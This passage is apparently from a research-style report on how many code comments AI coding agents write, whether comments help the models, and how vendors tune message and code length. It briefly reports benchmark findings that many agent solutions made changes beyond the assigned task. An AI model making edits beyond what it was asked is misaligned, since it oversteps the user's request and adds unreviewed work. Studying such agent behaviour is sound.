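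Comparing models is difficult for a similar reason. The writers are mostly anonymous and use different versions, effort settings and instructions, and some mix several models in one project. The agent's system prompt also matters. Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, published in July 2026, that its coding agent, Claude Code, was no longer instructed to write no comments by default. Some of what users noticed in August may therefore have come from the new prompt. In older projects, the model may also have been copying comments from earlier sessions.

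The reports are weakest on causes. Users proposed that Claude treats comments as a kind of memory, that Anthropic trains it on its own successful sessions, and that wordiness earns the company more money. A theory can spread within a discussion without any new evidence. The programmer who concluded that Claude was writing down its thoughts said they couldn't identify the problem until they read someone else's remark, so their agreement doesn't count as a second observation.

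A more useful report would include the project as it was before the edit, the full transcript, the model's settings and the resulting comments. Others could then check whether each comment refers to something that appears only in the session. They could also repeat the task in a new session with no earlier discussion. If the model still wrote "as discussed", the phrase would probably come from training.

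## How many comments five coding agents write in open-source projects

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted comments in thousands of changes that human programmers and five coding agents made to open-source projects. Three of the agents commented much more than the humans. The other two, like the humans, added no comments in at least half of their changes.

### Where the changes came from

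The pull requests come from *AIDev* (2026), a public dataset of changes that coding agents proposed on GitHub. Kraishan used the part that covers projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). This part holds 33,596 pull requests by Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Cognition's Devin.

For comparison, Kraishan took 4,027 human pull requests from 810 projects that agents also worked on, capping the number from each project. Both sets date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. The human and agent pull requests are matched by date but not by task, and only partly by project, because 71 percent of the agents' pull requests come from projects outside the 810.

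A program then counted comment lines among the lines that each change added. It covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and skipped changes of more than 5,000 added lines because they were probably auto-generated. That left 8,933 changes with about 1.35 million added lines. The comment ratio here is the share of added lines that are comments, so a change that adds 50 lines, four of them comments, has a ratio of 0.08.

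| Author | Changes analysed | Median comment ratio | Median size in changed lines (all pull requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 241 | 0.076 | 495 |
| Copilot | 1,102 | 0.065 | 76 |
| Cursor | 571 | 0.042 | 96 |
| Codex | 4,570 | 0 | 63 |
| Devin | 1,224 | 0 | 61 |
| Humans | 1,225 | 0 | 52 |

A median of zero doesn't show how heavily an agent comments its code when it comments at all. An agent that put no comments in 51 percent of its changes, and made every fifth line a comment in the rest, would still have a median of zero.

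Kraishan compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the changes by comment ratio and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. With almost 9,000 changes, even a tiny difference could pass this test, so the size of the effect matters more. The measure of size here is epsilon-squared, which is near 0 when the groups differ no more than chance would produce and near 1 when the group almost determines the rank. It depends on the test result H, the number of groups k and the number of changes n:

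$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{H - k + 1}{n - k} = \frac{868.5 - 6 + 1}{8933 - 6} \approx 0.097$$

Authorship therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in rank, and the rest is variation within each author group. Authorship had much less to do with how deeply the code was nested (0.013) or how much it branched (0.011).

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) also found denser comments in Claude Code's changes than in the other agents' changes, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.39. If you pick one change by Claude Code and one by another agent at random, Claude Code's is 39 percentage points more likely than the other to have the denser comments. But Ghaleb used the same dataset as Kraishan, so this mostly confirms Kraishan's counting.

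### Heavy commenting depends on the agent

Codex wrote 59 percent of the agent changes that Kraishan analysed, and its median was the same as the humans', which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all AI code has too many comments. A single average for "AI code" would mostly reflect Codex's changes and understate how heavily Claude Code and Copilot comment.

The results also suggest that training on conversation is not enough by itself to fill code with comments, since OpenAI trains its models on conversation too and Codex does not have the same habit. Something that differs between the products must also matter, such as the rest of the training, the system prompt or the work people give each agent.

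If wordiness is a general habit, agents that write long messages should also write more comments. Ghaleb measured pull request descriptions and commit messages, which allows a rough comparison. Codex was terse in both, and its median change had no comments. Claude Code and Copilot commented the most. Claude Code also wrote the longest commit messages, with a median of 231 characters against 58 for the next agent, and Copilot wrote long descriptions. However, Devin wrote fairly long commit messages and few comments, while Cursor wrote plain descriptions and commented more than Devin. With two exceptions among five products, the pattern is weak, and a company could produce it by telling its agent to be brief or thorough in everything.

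Ghaleb also trained a program to recognise which agent had written a change. It did much better when given descriptions and commit messages (a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) than when given the added code and its comments (0.59). The program read only the first 4,000 characters of code, but three other ways of representing the code did no better.

Kraishan's data identify the product behind each change but not the model. Cursor lets its users choose between models, so its figure may combine results from several. The changes were 16 to 23 months old by December 2026. When they were made, Claude Code ran mostly on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, and GPT-5 had not come out. The data end about a year before users complained about Opus 5, and before Anthropic changed Claude Code's instructions on comments, so they can't show how much any of these agents comments today.

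### What the comment ratio misses

Suppose a change to an online shop adds 100 lines, including this comment:

```python
# Retry a failed payment only once, and wait ten minutes first.
# The bank sometimes reports a failure while the payment is still going
# through, so an immediate retry can charge the customer twice. The bank
# settles these cases within eight minutes, and ten leaves a margin.
# A second retry would rescue a few more payments, but the bank suspends
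# shops that try the same card more than twice in a day.
# Both limits are in our contract with the bank. They don't apply to
# transfers, which this program never retries.
```

Another change also adds 100 lines, including these and five more comments like them:

```python
# Get the customer
customer = get_customer(order)
# Get the card
card = customer.card
# Charge the card
charge(card, order.total)
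```

Both changes have eight comment lines and score 0.08. The first comment could keep someone from charging customers twice, while the comments that restate the code could be deleted without losing anything. Claude Code's median of 0.076 is consistent with either kind of change, so its higher rate of commenting doesn't by itself show that it comments too much.

The ratio also falls when the code is wordy. If the second change took 200 lines to do the same job, its eight useless comments would give a ratio of only 0.04. Line breaks also affect the ratio, because a comment on one long line counts once, but counts four times if the author splits it over four lines.

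Kraishan doesn't specify whether docstrings count as comments. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) counted lines of multi-line strings, the usual form of a docstring, in 3,858 Python pull requests from the same dataset. Agents added 16.5 such lines on average and humans 15.8, not a significant difference, but humans removed 26.3 on average and agents 8.5. Agents may therefore leave more old documentation in place. But multi-line strings also hold other text, such as database queries, and a few large deletions could have raised the human average.

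### Size, tasks and human editing

Claude Code's typical change was almost ten times as long as a human one. Length alone can affect the median ratio, because short changes can easily have no comments by chance. If each added line had a 1 percent chance of being a comment, 59 percent of 52-line changes (0.99⁵²) would have no comments, so their median ratio would be 0. Fewer than 1 percent of 495-line changes would have no comments, and their median ratio would be about 0.01.

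But size can't easily explain the wide gap between Claude Code and the humans. If humans commented at a rate of 7.6 percent, only about 2 percent of their 52-line changes would have no comments, though the true share would be higher because real comments come in clusters. Size also can't explain why Copilot's median was 0.065 and Devin's was 0, because their typical changes were of similar length. Kraishan checked whether size affected the study's security results but reports no such check for comments.

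The agents also did different work. A new feature may need more explanation than a corrected typo, and commenting customs vary between programming languages. Some projects ask for comments and others discourage them, and an agent that imitates the surrounding files will tend to do what the project prefers. Comparing the same kind of task in the same project would be fairer, but dividing Claude Code's 241 changes that way would leave few in each group.

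We also don't know how many comments people deleted before they submitted a change. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, but Claude Code works under the developer's account, so the developer may well tidy the code first, which would make Claude Code's figure too low.

There could also be an error in the other direction. According to Ghaleb, the dataset counts a change as Claude Code's only if the commit message contains the credit line that the agent adds, "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Someone who carefully deletes needless comments may also delete that line, which would remove the change from Claude Code's total and might even put it in the human sample. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 5 percent of the dataset's 6,618 "human" pull requests. Hidden use is probably more common, but 5 percent alone would hardly move the human median.

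### Excessive documentation in solved benchmark tasks

A human solution to the same task helps in judging whether comments are needed. Wang and colleagues used such solutions to measure overlong solutions on SWE-bench Verified, comparing the length in characters of a model's solution with that of the fix the project had accepted. They first removed new files, non-Python files, and changes to tests from both, so that a leftover script wouldn't count as extra length.

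When the model's version was longer than the human's, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read the task and both versions, then picked one or more of five causes for the extra length. One of these, "excessive documentation", covered comments on obvious code, comments on the change itself, and docstrings that the human version didn't have.

Among correct solutions that were longer than the human ones, about 20 to 30 percent had excessive documentation. Needless error handling was about as common, and changes beyond the task were much more common (50 to 65 percent). If, say, 60 percent of a model's correct solutions were longer than the human ones, 12 to 18 percent of all its correct solutions would have excessive documentation. A solution could be labeled this way for a single needless comment, so the percentage does not measure how much of the extra text was documentation.

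Some useful comments probably got the label too, because the judges treated the human fix as optimal, and programmers who know a project well may leave out explanations that other people need. The judges could also have missed unwanted comments, since the category for changes beyond the task includes comments unrelated to the fix, and the comparison leaves out new files. Wang and colleagues describe no human check of these labels. The two judges gave broadly similar totals, but they followed the same instructions and could have made the same mistakes.

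In the benchmark, the agent works alone from a written task, so its comments about what changed can't come from a conversation with a user. They could still come from the agent's own earlier messages and failed attempts, or from training. The category also includes comments that restate the code, so its frequency doesn't show how often agents wrote comments about changes.

### Whether reviewers remove needless comments

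No published study seems to sort the code comments in agents' pull requests by purpose and then track what happens to them. The closest work covers reviewers' remarks and later edits.

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort about 19,000 remarks on agents' code by theme. Documentation made up 11.4 percent, restructuring and redundancy 14 percent, and style 10.3 percent. A request to delete a needless comment could belong to any of these themes. A request to add a comment would probably count as documentation, so the documentation figure may mix complaints about too many comments with complaints about too few.

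*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 accepted pull requests from Claude Code, 214 of which changed between submission and acceptance. Some of the changes made comments and other documentation match the new code, because the agent had often updated only some of it. The reviewers evidently cared whether comments were accurate, but this doesn't show whether they deleted accurate comments that nobody needed.

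Project maintainers rarely seem to reject a change specifically for its comments. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop and sorted the stated reasons into 23 types. None of the types is about excessive comments. The closest is an "AI fingerprint", such as a message that the AI left in the source code, which maintainers mentioned in seven cases. But maintainers gave no reason for hundreds of the pull requests, and for 117 they said only that the work looked AI-generated. Comments could have contributed to that impression.

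Two other studies examine the comments themselves. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used a detector to guess which comments came from language models. The share it flagged stayed fairly stable over time, and relatively few of the flagged comments were grammatical sentences. Grammar is a poor guide to usefulness, though, since a fragment like "Compensate for border" may help a reader. *Talking to Itself While Coding* measured the content of comments from 88 models, but the models were solving programming problems, with no project to maintain and no reviewer.

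GitHub usually keeps the successive versions of a pull request, so researchers could often run a more direct test. They could sort the comments in an agent's first version by kind, then check which ones remain when the project accepts the change and again a year later. They would need to compare the comments' survival with that of nearby code, since people delete many comments along with the code they describe. If comments that restate the code disappeared faster than the code itself, that would mean that reviewers find them worth removing. If they mostly survived, later agents would have more of them to imitate.

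## Whether writing comments helps the model that writes them

A comment that a reviewer would delete may still have helped the model that wrote it. One theory on Hacker News about Opus 5 was that Claude treats comments as a kind of memory. If so, forbidding comments could make its code worse.

Such notes could help in two ways. First, a comment can guide the code that the model writes after it. Suppose a model is checking a calendar for double bookings and writes this:

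```python
# Sort by start time, so that clashing bookings end up side by side
bookings.sort(key=lambda b: b.start)
```

After the model writes the comment "Sort by start time", it is much more likely to write the line that sorts the bookings, and later a loop that compares only neighbouring bookings. The comment was a plan when the model wrote it, because the code did not exist yet. It looks like repetition to a human reader, who sees the comment and the code together.

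Second, the comment stays in the file. An agent that opens the file in a later session has no information about the first session except what it can read. The two benefits need separate tests, because a comment could help the model that writes it and mislead the next one.

### Early experiments on training data and prompts

Song, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested in *Code Needs Comments* whether models learn more from commented code. They further trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 12.8 million Python code samples. One version of the data had no comments, one had the original comments, and one had extra comments written by another model. The table shows how many problems the model solved at the first attempt on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises.

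| Further training | Comments' share of characters | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.3% | 20.8% |
| Code without comments | 0% | 16.5% | 19.0% |
| Code with original comments | 22% | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| Code with extra comments | 33% | 23.2% | 29.2% |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the original comments helped the model solve one more problem, and the extra comments helped it solve another ten. Code Llama, which is better at programming than Llama 2, wrote the extra comments after learning from about 4,400 examples that GPT-4 had annotated, so the comments may have passed on some of the stronger models' knowledge. For Code Llama, adding the extra comments to the same training files raised its HumanEval score from 33.5 to 39.0 percent, but its MBPP score fell from 44.8 to 43.0 percent.

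In *Comments as Natural Logic Pivots*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked small models to write programs "with comments to explain the logic". With that request, StarCoder-7B solved 39.2 percent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 35.9 percent without it. The share it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 63.0 to 70.1 percent. On MBPP, however, its first-attempt score fell from 42.8 to 41.1 percent.

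Asking the same model to plan step by step before coding cut its HumanEval score to 22.4 percent. Chen and colleagues think comments suit small models because the models' training data is full of comments. As evidence, they show that models predict the same explanations more easily when they are spread through the code than when they are listed before or after it. But the explanations were originally comments, so the lists may just have been awkward to read.

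### Correct, wrong and forbidden comments

*Talking to Itself While Coding* tests more directly whether comments guide code. The researchers took comments that a strong model had written at the top of its solution to a competition problem, put them at the start of a weaker model's answer, and let the weaker model continue. When the strong model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker models' success rate by 17.2 percentage points on average. In one example, the small model Qwen3-8B had multiplied numbers that it should have added. It solved the problem after it was given comments with the instruction to add them.

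The researchers next made the comments wrong by changing one step or the name of the algorithm, while keeping their length and tone. Qwen3-8B solved 48.2 percent of these problems with the altered comments, compared with 53.6 percent without the comments and 70.8 percent with the originals. Comments about a different problem lowered the weaker models' success rate by an average of 20.8 percentage points. So models do follow the comments they are given, and they can do worse with wrong comments than with none.

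But those comments contained a stronger model's solution, whereas a model's own comments can contain only what it has worked out itself. Among nine instructions about comments tried on the four weaker models, only one combination of instruction and model produced a reliable gain. Qwen3-8B improved by 4.4 points when told to comment in detail, about a quarter of its gain from the strong models' comments.

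Forbidding comments harmed some models badly. The table shows eight of the 14 models in this test.

| Model | Comments' share of normal output | Solved normally | Solved with comments forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59% | 53.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 40% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 39% | 59.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
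| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 69.1% | 72.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1% | 85.1% | 84.8% |

Only the losses of Gemma, Gemini, GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek were statistically significant. The three largest losses were all in models that normally comment heavily, as expected if those models rely on their comments. Qwen3-235B and MiMo also comment heavily, but their scores hardly changed. This may be because they only partly followed the instruction, and comments still made up about a quarter of their output.

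The losses may have another explanation. The instruction also prohibited "any explanatory text", so a model that usually plans in prose before the code could no longer do so. These models may benefit from writing before they commit to an answer, whether in comments or elsewhere.

Asking for more detailed comments didn't always help. It raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score by 5.8 points but lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's by 8.1 and Gemma's by 11.5. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell from 45.3 to 32.6 percent when it had to describe what each part of the code did, but didn't change when its comments gave reasons. GPT-OSS-120B improved with both kinds of comment.

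*Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) suggests that notes in the middle of the code can help even models that reason before they answer. It describes models trained to stop and reason at any point in a program. These models tended to stop where the next token was hard to predict, and they did better than models that reasoned only beforehand. The notes don't have to be comments that stay in the file, though.

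### Reasoning that moves into the visible answer

If comments stand in for reasoning text, a model should write more of them when it cannot reason first. *Talking to Itself While Coding* lists comment shares for two Claude models with thinking on and off but doesn't compare the two settings. Comments made up 20.6 percent of Claude Opus 4's output with thinking on and 26.8 percent with it off. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 15.9 and 24.6 percent.

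That is the expected direction, but most of the comments remained when the models could think first. OpenAI's o3-mini also wrote about the same share of comments (45 to 46 percent) at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These figures measure only the amount of comment text, so the extra comments could be ordinary explanations.

Outside programming, reasoning clearly does move into the answer when thinking is turned off or down. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, turned thinking off, or as low as it would go, in six models and had another model check the visible answers for reasoning. It found reasoning in 5 percent of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46 percent of multiple-choice answers and almost 100 percent of answers to open-ended maths problems. Writing a program is also open-ended, but the study didn't test it.

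A prompt that asks only for a clearly marked final answer allows a model to show its working. When the prompt instead demanded the answer "directly without any reasoning", 62 percent of the maths answers still contained reasoning. That prompt also lowered accuracy by about 15 points for the models whose thinking was fully off.

In a harsher test, Lei and colleagues began each reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and the model had to continue from there. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 84 to 33 percent in the four models tested this way. Some replies put the working inside the answer box, which is probably the closest parallel to a reasoning note in a source file.

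Anthropic reports that with thinking off, internal tags and unexecuted commands occasionally spill into Opus 5's visible text. The misplaced commands are most common in work that uses many tools, such as search. Anthropic first recommends leaving thinking on at low effort, which works better than turning it off for most tasks and costs about the same. Developers who must turn it off can add an instruction that lets the model write a brief sentence before using a tool. This instruction would make sense if part of the problem is that the model has nowhere else to put the text.

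These faults show that text meant for one place can end up in another, but not that comments arise in the same way. A stray tag is a formatting error, while comments are a normal part of programs, and models are trained on vast numbers of them in human code. A model could write "a lock file would also work" because it had no other place to reason, or because its training examples contained such comments.

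### Comments that a later session reads

The second supposed benefit depends on whether existing comments help the next agent. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that models trained on commented code fixed two to three times as many bugs when the faulty code came with comments. But those comments came from existing projects, and notes that an agent leaves for itself may be less useful.

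*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) did test such notes, though in a file of agent instructions rather than in code. Over 51 rounds, agents revised the file to meet requirements that they could discover only by trial and error. Without comments, the file grew to about three times its necessary size. When agents could record the reasoning behind each instruction in comments, the file ended only 1.4 percent larger than necessary and met just as many requirements. Agents that wrote comments but never read them lost about half of this benefit.

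Removing the ideas that earlier agents had ruled out also made the results clearly worse. A remark about a rejected approach could therefore stop a later agent from trying it again, even though the remark looks like clutter to a human reader.

Old comments can also be wrong. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) inserted false comments into short programs and asked 17 models what each program would output. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on average. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only about 3 points. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, lost 28 points on one set of programs when the comments gave plausible but false hints about the result. Telling models to ignore the comments helped only partly. DeepSeek-V3, working step by step, scored 92 percent without false comments, 70 percent with them, and 82 percent when also told to ignore them. All these models are old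 now, and the comments were deliberately false.

More recent agents made a similar mistake with instruction files. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), an outdated file contradicted the project's code. Claude Code followed the code in only 7.5 percent of its choices and Codex in 0.8 percent. A one-sentence fix raised these figures to 94.4 and 88.3 percent. Agents may well give a comment less authority than an instruction file, so these figures don't measure how often an outdated comment would mislead them.

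### DoltHub's mass deletion

DoltHub's post *Comments Kill the Vibe* argues against leaving comments for coding agents. Its author had been building DoltLite, one of the company's version-controlled databases, almost entirely with such agents. In May 2026 the author had Codex, running GPT-5.5, delete the comments, reread the code and restore the essential comments. Codex removed 9,359 comment lines and put back 193, or about 2 percent. The author reports that the agents worked better afterwards.

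The post gives two reasons why comments might hinder the model. They take up space in the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. They also go out of date, because nothing checks them. A comment saying that a function validates its input may remain long after someone has removed the validation.

Both reasons are plausible, but this wasn't a controlled test. DoltHub published no success rates, times or costs from before or after the deletion. The agents didn't repeat the same tasks, so the later ones may have been easier, and the post's author already believed that comments were harmful. DoltHub also didn't report how many of the deleted comments were wrong. If a few hundred false comments caused most of the harm, correcting them would have brought most of the benefit without losing the others.

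Mass deletion can remove useful information, as in the post's own example, a long comment on a search for the common ancestor of two versions. The author thinks an agent could infer the whole comment from the code. Much of it does describe the code, but it also explains that a simple method is good enough because Dolt's merge rules accept any common ancestor. Without that explanation, an agent that saw only this function might replace the method with a needlessly complicated one.

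A better test would give agents the same tasks on two copies of the project, one with the comments and one without. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) used paired copies to compare tidy and messy code. It had to check the effect of comments separately, because useful comments can shorten an agent's search while empty ones only give it more to read.

### An experiment that could settle the question

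No published study seems to have varied reasoning and comments together. An experiment could give one model the same programming tasks in fresh sessions under four conditions, with reasoning on or off and comments allowed or forbidden. These invented results would support the working-notes hypothesis:

| | Comments allowed | Comments forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 80% correct | 79% correct |
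| Reasoning off | 70% correct | 60% correct |

Here the ban lowers the score by 1 point when the model can reason first and by 10 points when it can't, so comments seem to partly replace reasoning. If the drop were the same in both rows, comments might still help, but not as a replacement for reasoning text.

People who didn't know the settings would also count the reasoning notes in the two conditions that allow comments. Many more notes with reasoning off would point to spillover, while equal numbers would suggest a habit from training. All four conditions should allow the same amount of prose outside the code, or the ban on comments would again become a ban on planning. With Opus 5, the effort setting would have to stay at "high" or below throughout, because thinking can't be turned off above that level.

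To test whether comments help in later sessions, the researchers could strip the comments from half of the finished programs and ask new agents to add a feature to every program. Some of the remaining comments should be out of date, as they would be in a real project.

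## Claude Code's 25-word limit and Cursor's settings for GPT-5

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the length of the messages that its coding agent, Claude Code, writes while working. Anthropic withdrew the limit four days later, after finding that the limit had made the agent slightly worse at programming. The limit applied to messages, not code comments, but it raises the same question of whether text that readers find superfluous is useful to the model.

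### Four days with a word limit

A coding agent alternates between writing text and making *tool calls*, which open a file, run a test or change some code. Between tool calls, the agent usually writes what it has just found or will do next. At the end, it writes a final reply.

Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was verbose. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April, this made the model "smarter on hard problems" but used more tokens. The company tried to reduce the verbosity through training, the system prompt, and changes to how the product handles thinking. One line in the prompt limited final replies to 100 words and included the instruction "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Only the limit on final replies had an exception, for tasks that required more detail.

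Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After the release, while investigating complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed individual lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect (a method called ablation). One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

The report also describes two earlier faults, which had nothing to do with the word limits:

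| Change to Claude Code | In effect (2026) | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Slightly worse programming |

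Users had been complaining since early March, so the word limits can't have caused most of the complaints. Complaints from the last four days are hard to attribute, because Opus 4.7 arrived on the same day as the limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, in which she found that the agent's reasoning had become shallower and that it had begun to edit code before researching the problem. Shallower reasoning is better explained by the first two faults than by the word limits.

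The evidence against the word limits is therefore the 3 percent drop, and Anthropic published few details about it. It didn't name the test, give a margin of error or explain whether it meant 3 percentage points. A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the agent has a 70 percent chance of solving each. Two runs with exactly the same prompt would then typically differ by

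$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points, about as much as the reported drop. Averaging 20 runs of each version would reduce this to about 0.65 points. (Real runs vary somewhat less, because an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.) The more tests a company runs, the likelier it is that one will show a drop by chance, although chance is a less convincing explanation when two models show the same drop.

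Anthropic attributes the harm to the line combined with other prompt changes, so the same limits might do more or less damage in another product. The company has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly on each model. It also wants changes meant for one model to apply only to that model, since a line written for Opus 4.7 had made Opus 4.6 worse too.

InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic announced the withdrawal. The phrases this user mentions, "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation", aren't in the line Anthropic published, so the company may well have removed that line and left others. The user wrote a script to counteract five suspected faults before each edit, and the output apparently improved. This is one person's experience with a script that changed several things at once,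 though InfoQ treats it as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis.

### Why shorter messages might lead to worse code

Anthropic didn't test why the limits did harm, so what follows is conjecture. The most obvious possibility is that an agent's messages also serve as notes to itself. Suppose an agent writes this after a failed test:

> The test fails because the import writes dates as day-month and the report reads them as month-day. I'll fix the report, since two other programs depend on the import format.

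That is 30 words, so to meet the limit, the agent might write "Test fails because import and report disagree on date order. Fixing the report." This version omits the reason for leaving the import alone, so if fixing the report doesn't work, the agent might change the import after all and break two other programs.

However, the agent may have recorded that reason in its hidden reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the session's history. It also had plenty of room to reason, since the default effort by then was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for the other models, though Anthropic doesn't mention which settings it used in the tests. The notes would matter most if the model reached some conclusions only while writing messages.

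Another possibility is that a model told to keep its messages short also reads fewer files or checks its work less. The Reddit user suspected something like this, blaming "short and concise" for the agent's failure to reread its sources.

The 100-word limit on final replies is a less likely cause, because the agent writes its final reply after its last edit. The limit could affect the code only if the user then asked for more work, though it could also lower the score if the test graded the reply.

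OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) advises developers who use GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to ask for thorough progress updates, which it says improve the model's performance as an agent. For harder tasks, it also recommends asking for a brief summary of the model's thinking at the start of the final answer. The guide gives no figures. With so little hidden reasoning, the model probably has to do some of its reasoning in the visible text, so this advice may not apply to Claude Code at high effort.

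OpenAI gave nearly the opposite advice for a later model. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers to remove requests for initial plans and status updates, because they can make the model stop before finishing. The likely reason is that an agent's turn usually ends when it writes a message without a tool call, so a progress report can accidentally become the final reply. Anthropic describes a similar fault in Claude Fable 5.1, which sometimes announces its next step and ends the turn without taking it.

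Researchers could test each of the two word limits separately, at low and high effort. If messages partly replace reasoning, the 25-word limit should do more harm at low effort. If the instruction makes the model less thorough in general, the model should open fewer files and run fewer tests, which the session logs would record.

### Long messages and terse code from GPT-5

The makers of Cursor tried GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and found its messages too long, with status updates and summaries that were relevant but interrupted the user's work. Its code was good but sometimes too terse to read easily, with mostly single-letter variable names. Kotha and colleagues describe both problems in their guide.

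This invented function shows the difference that names can make:

```python
def f(a, d):
    return [x for x in a if x.d < d and not x.p]
```

A clearer version does the same thing:

```python
def overdue_invoices(invoices, today):
    return [
        invoice
        for invoice in invoices
        if invoice.due_date < today and not invoice.is_paid
    ]
```

The second version is about three times as long, but the extra characters save the reader from guessing what `d` and `p` mean. Neither version has a comment.

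GPT-5 introduced a setting called *verbosity*, which affects the length of the visible answer but not of the reasoning. Cursor set it to low but made an exception for code in its instructions to the model: "Use high verbosity for writing code and code tools" (quoted in The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*). In a second passage of the system prompt, Cursor explained that users would see each edit as a proposed change, so the code should be quick to review, and asked for "appropriate variable names instead of single letters" (quoted in a Japanese blog post by tomoima525, 2025). Kotha and colleagues report that the result was concise messages and much more readable code, but they don't give any measurements.

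A single level of wordiness is unlikely to govern both a model's messages and its code. GPT-5 wrote long messages but terse code, and Cursor managed to shorten the messages while making the code longer.

The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Cursor judged the messages "too long" and the code "too terse" by its own preferences, and it may have wanted shorter messages and fuller code than a moderately wordy model produces. The single-letter names are better evidence, since most programmers would call them terse whatever message length they prefer. Cursor also changed message length and code terseness separately, but this shows only that a prompt can separate them, not that they were independent in training.

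The case is also weak evidence about comments, because Cursor's published complaints concern only names, and a file can have both cryptic names and long comments. The prompt did ask for comments where needed, so Cursor evidently didn't think GPT-5 wrote too many.

Liang (2025), in *Why Gemini 2.5 Pro Won't Stop Talking (And How to Fix It)*, complained of the reverse problem in Gemini, which wrote excessive comments and repeated code without changing it. Adding "Minimize prose" to the prompt didn't help. This was a small test by a company that sells evaluation software, and the model is old now. But together with the Cursor case, the test suggests that developers need to specify whether they want less text in the messages, the comments or the code itself.

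GPT-5 may have written such terse code because code and messages were rewarded differently. Raters' preference for longer answers could have lengthened the messages, while variable names don't affect how code scores on tests. This is a guess, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

Terse code is still a concern with OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends telling the model not to use shorter variable names, fewer lines or dense one-liners "as substitutes for simplicity". The same suggested prompt includes a request for comments that a human can understand.

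### Thinking, replies, updates and files

Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 treats the length of four kinds of text separately. Only one has its own setting, called *effort*. Developers have to write instructions to control the length of the other three.

| Text | How to change its length | What Anthropic suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Effort setting | Start at high, and use lower levels where quality holds |
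| Replies to the user | Instruction | Ask for brevity, and repeat the request near the end of a long prompt |
| Progress updates | Instruction | One sentence before the first tool call, then an update only for an important finding or a change of direction |
| Reports and other documents | Instruction | Cover the substance without filler sections or redundant summaries |

Lowering Opus 5's effort setting doesn't reliably shorten its replies because, according to Anthropic, the setting controls how much the model thinks rather than how much it writes. A developer who lowers it to get shorter answers may get answers of the same length that the model has thought about less.

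Anthropic found that the effort setting barely changes the length of visible replies from Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. At high effort and above, the model does hidden thinking before almost every reply, even to a greeting. An instruction to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop this thinking at medium effort or above.

Anthropic's suggestion for progress updates describes when an update is useful and, unlike the 25-word limit it had tried in Claude Code, sets no length after the opening sentence. An agent following the suggestion could stay silent through ten routine tool calls and then use 60 words to explain why its plan has changed. The 25-word limit would have allowed ten trivial updates but not that explanation. Anthropic doesn't report comparing the two approaches, but it says that positive examples of the desired style tend to work better than lists of things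 to avoid.

OpenAI has also recommended strict limits, suggesting that GPT-5.1 users combine the verbosity setting with an instruction such as "at most 2 concise sentences". That is probably stricter than Anthropic's 100 words, but it applies to the final answer, which the model writes after the work is done. OpenAI doesn't report whether the limit affects code quality.

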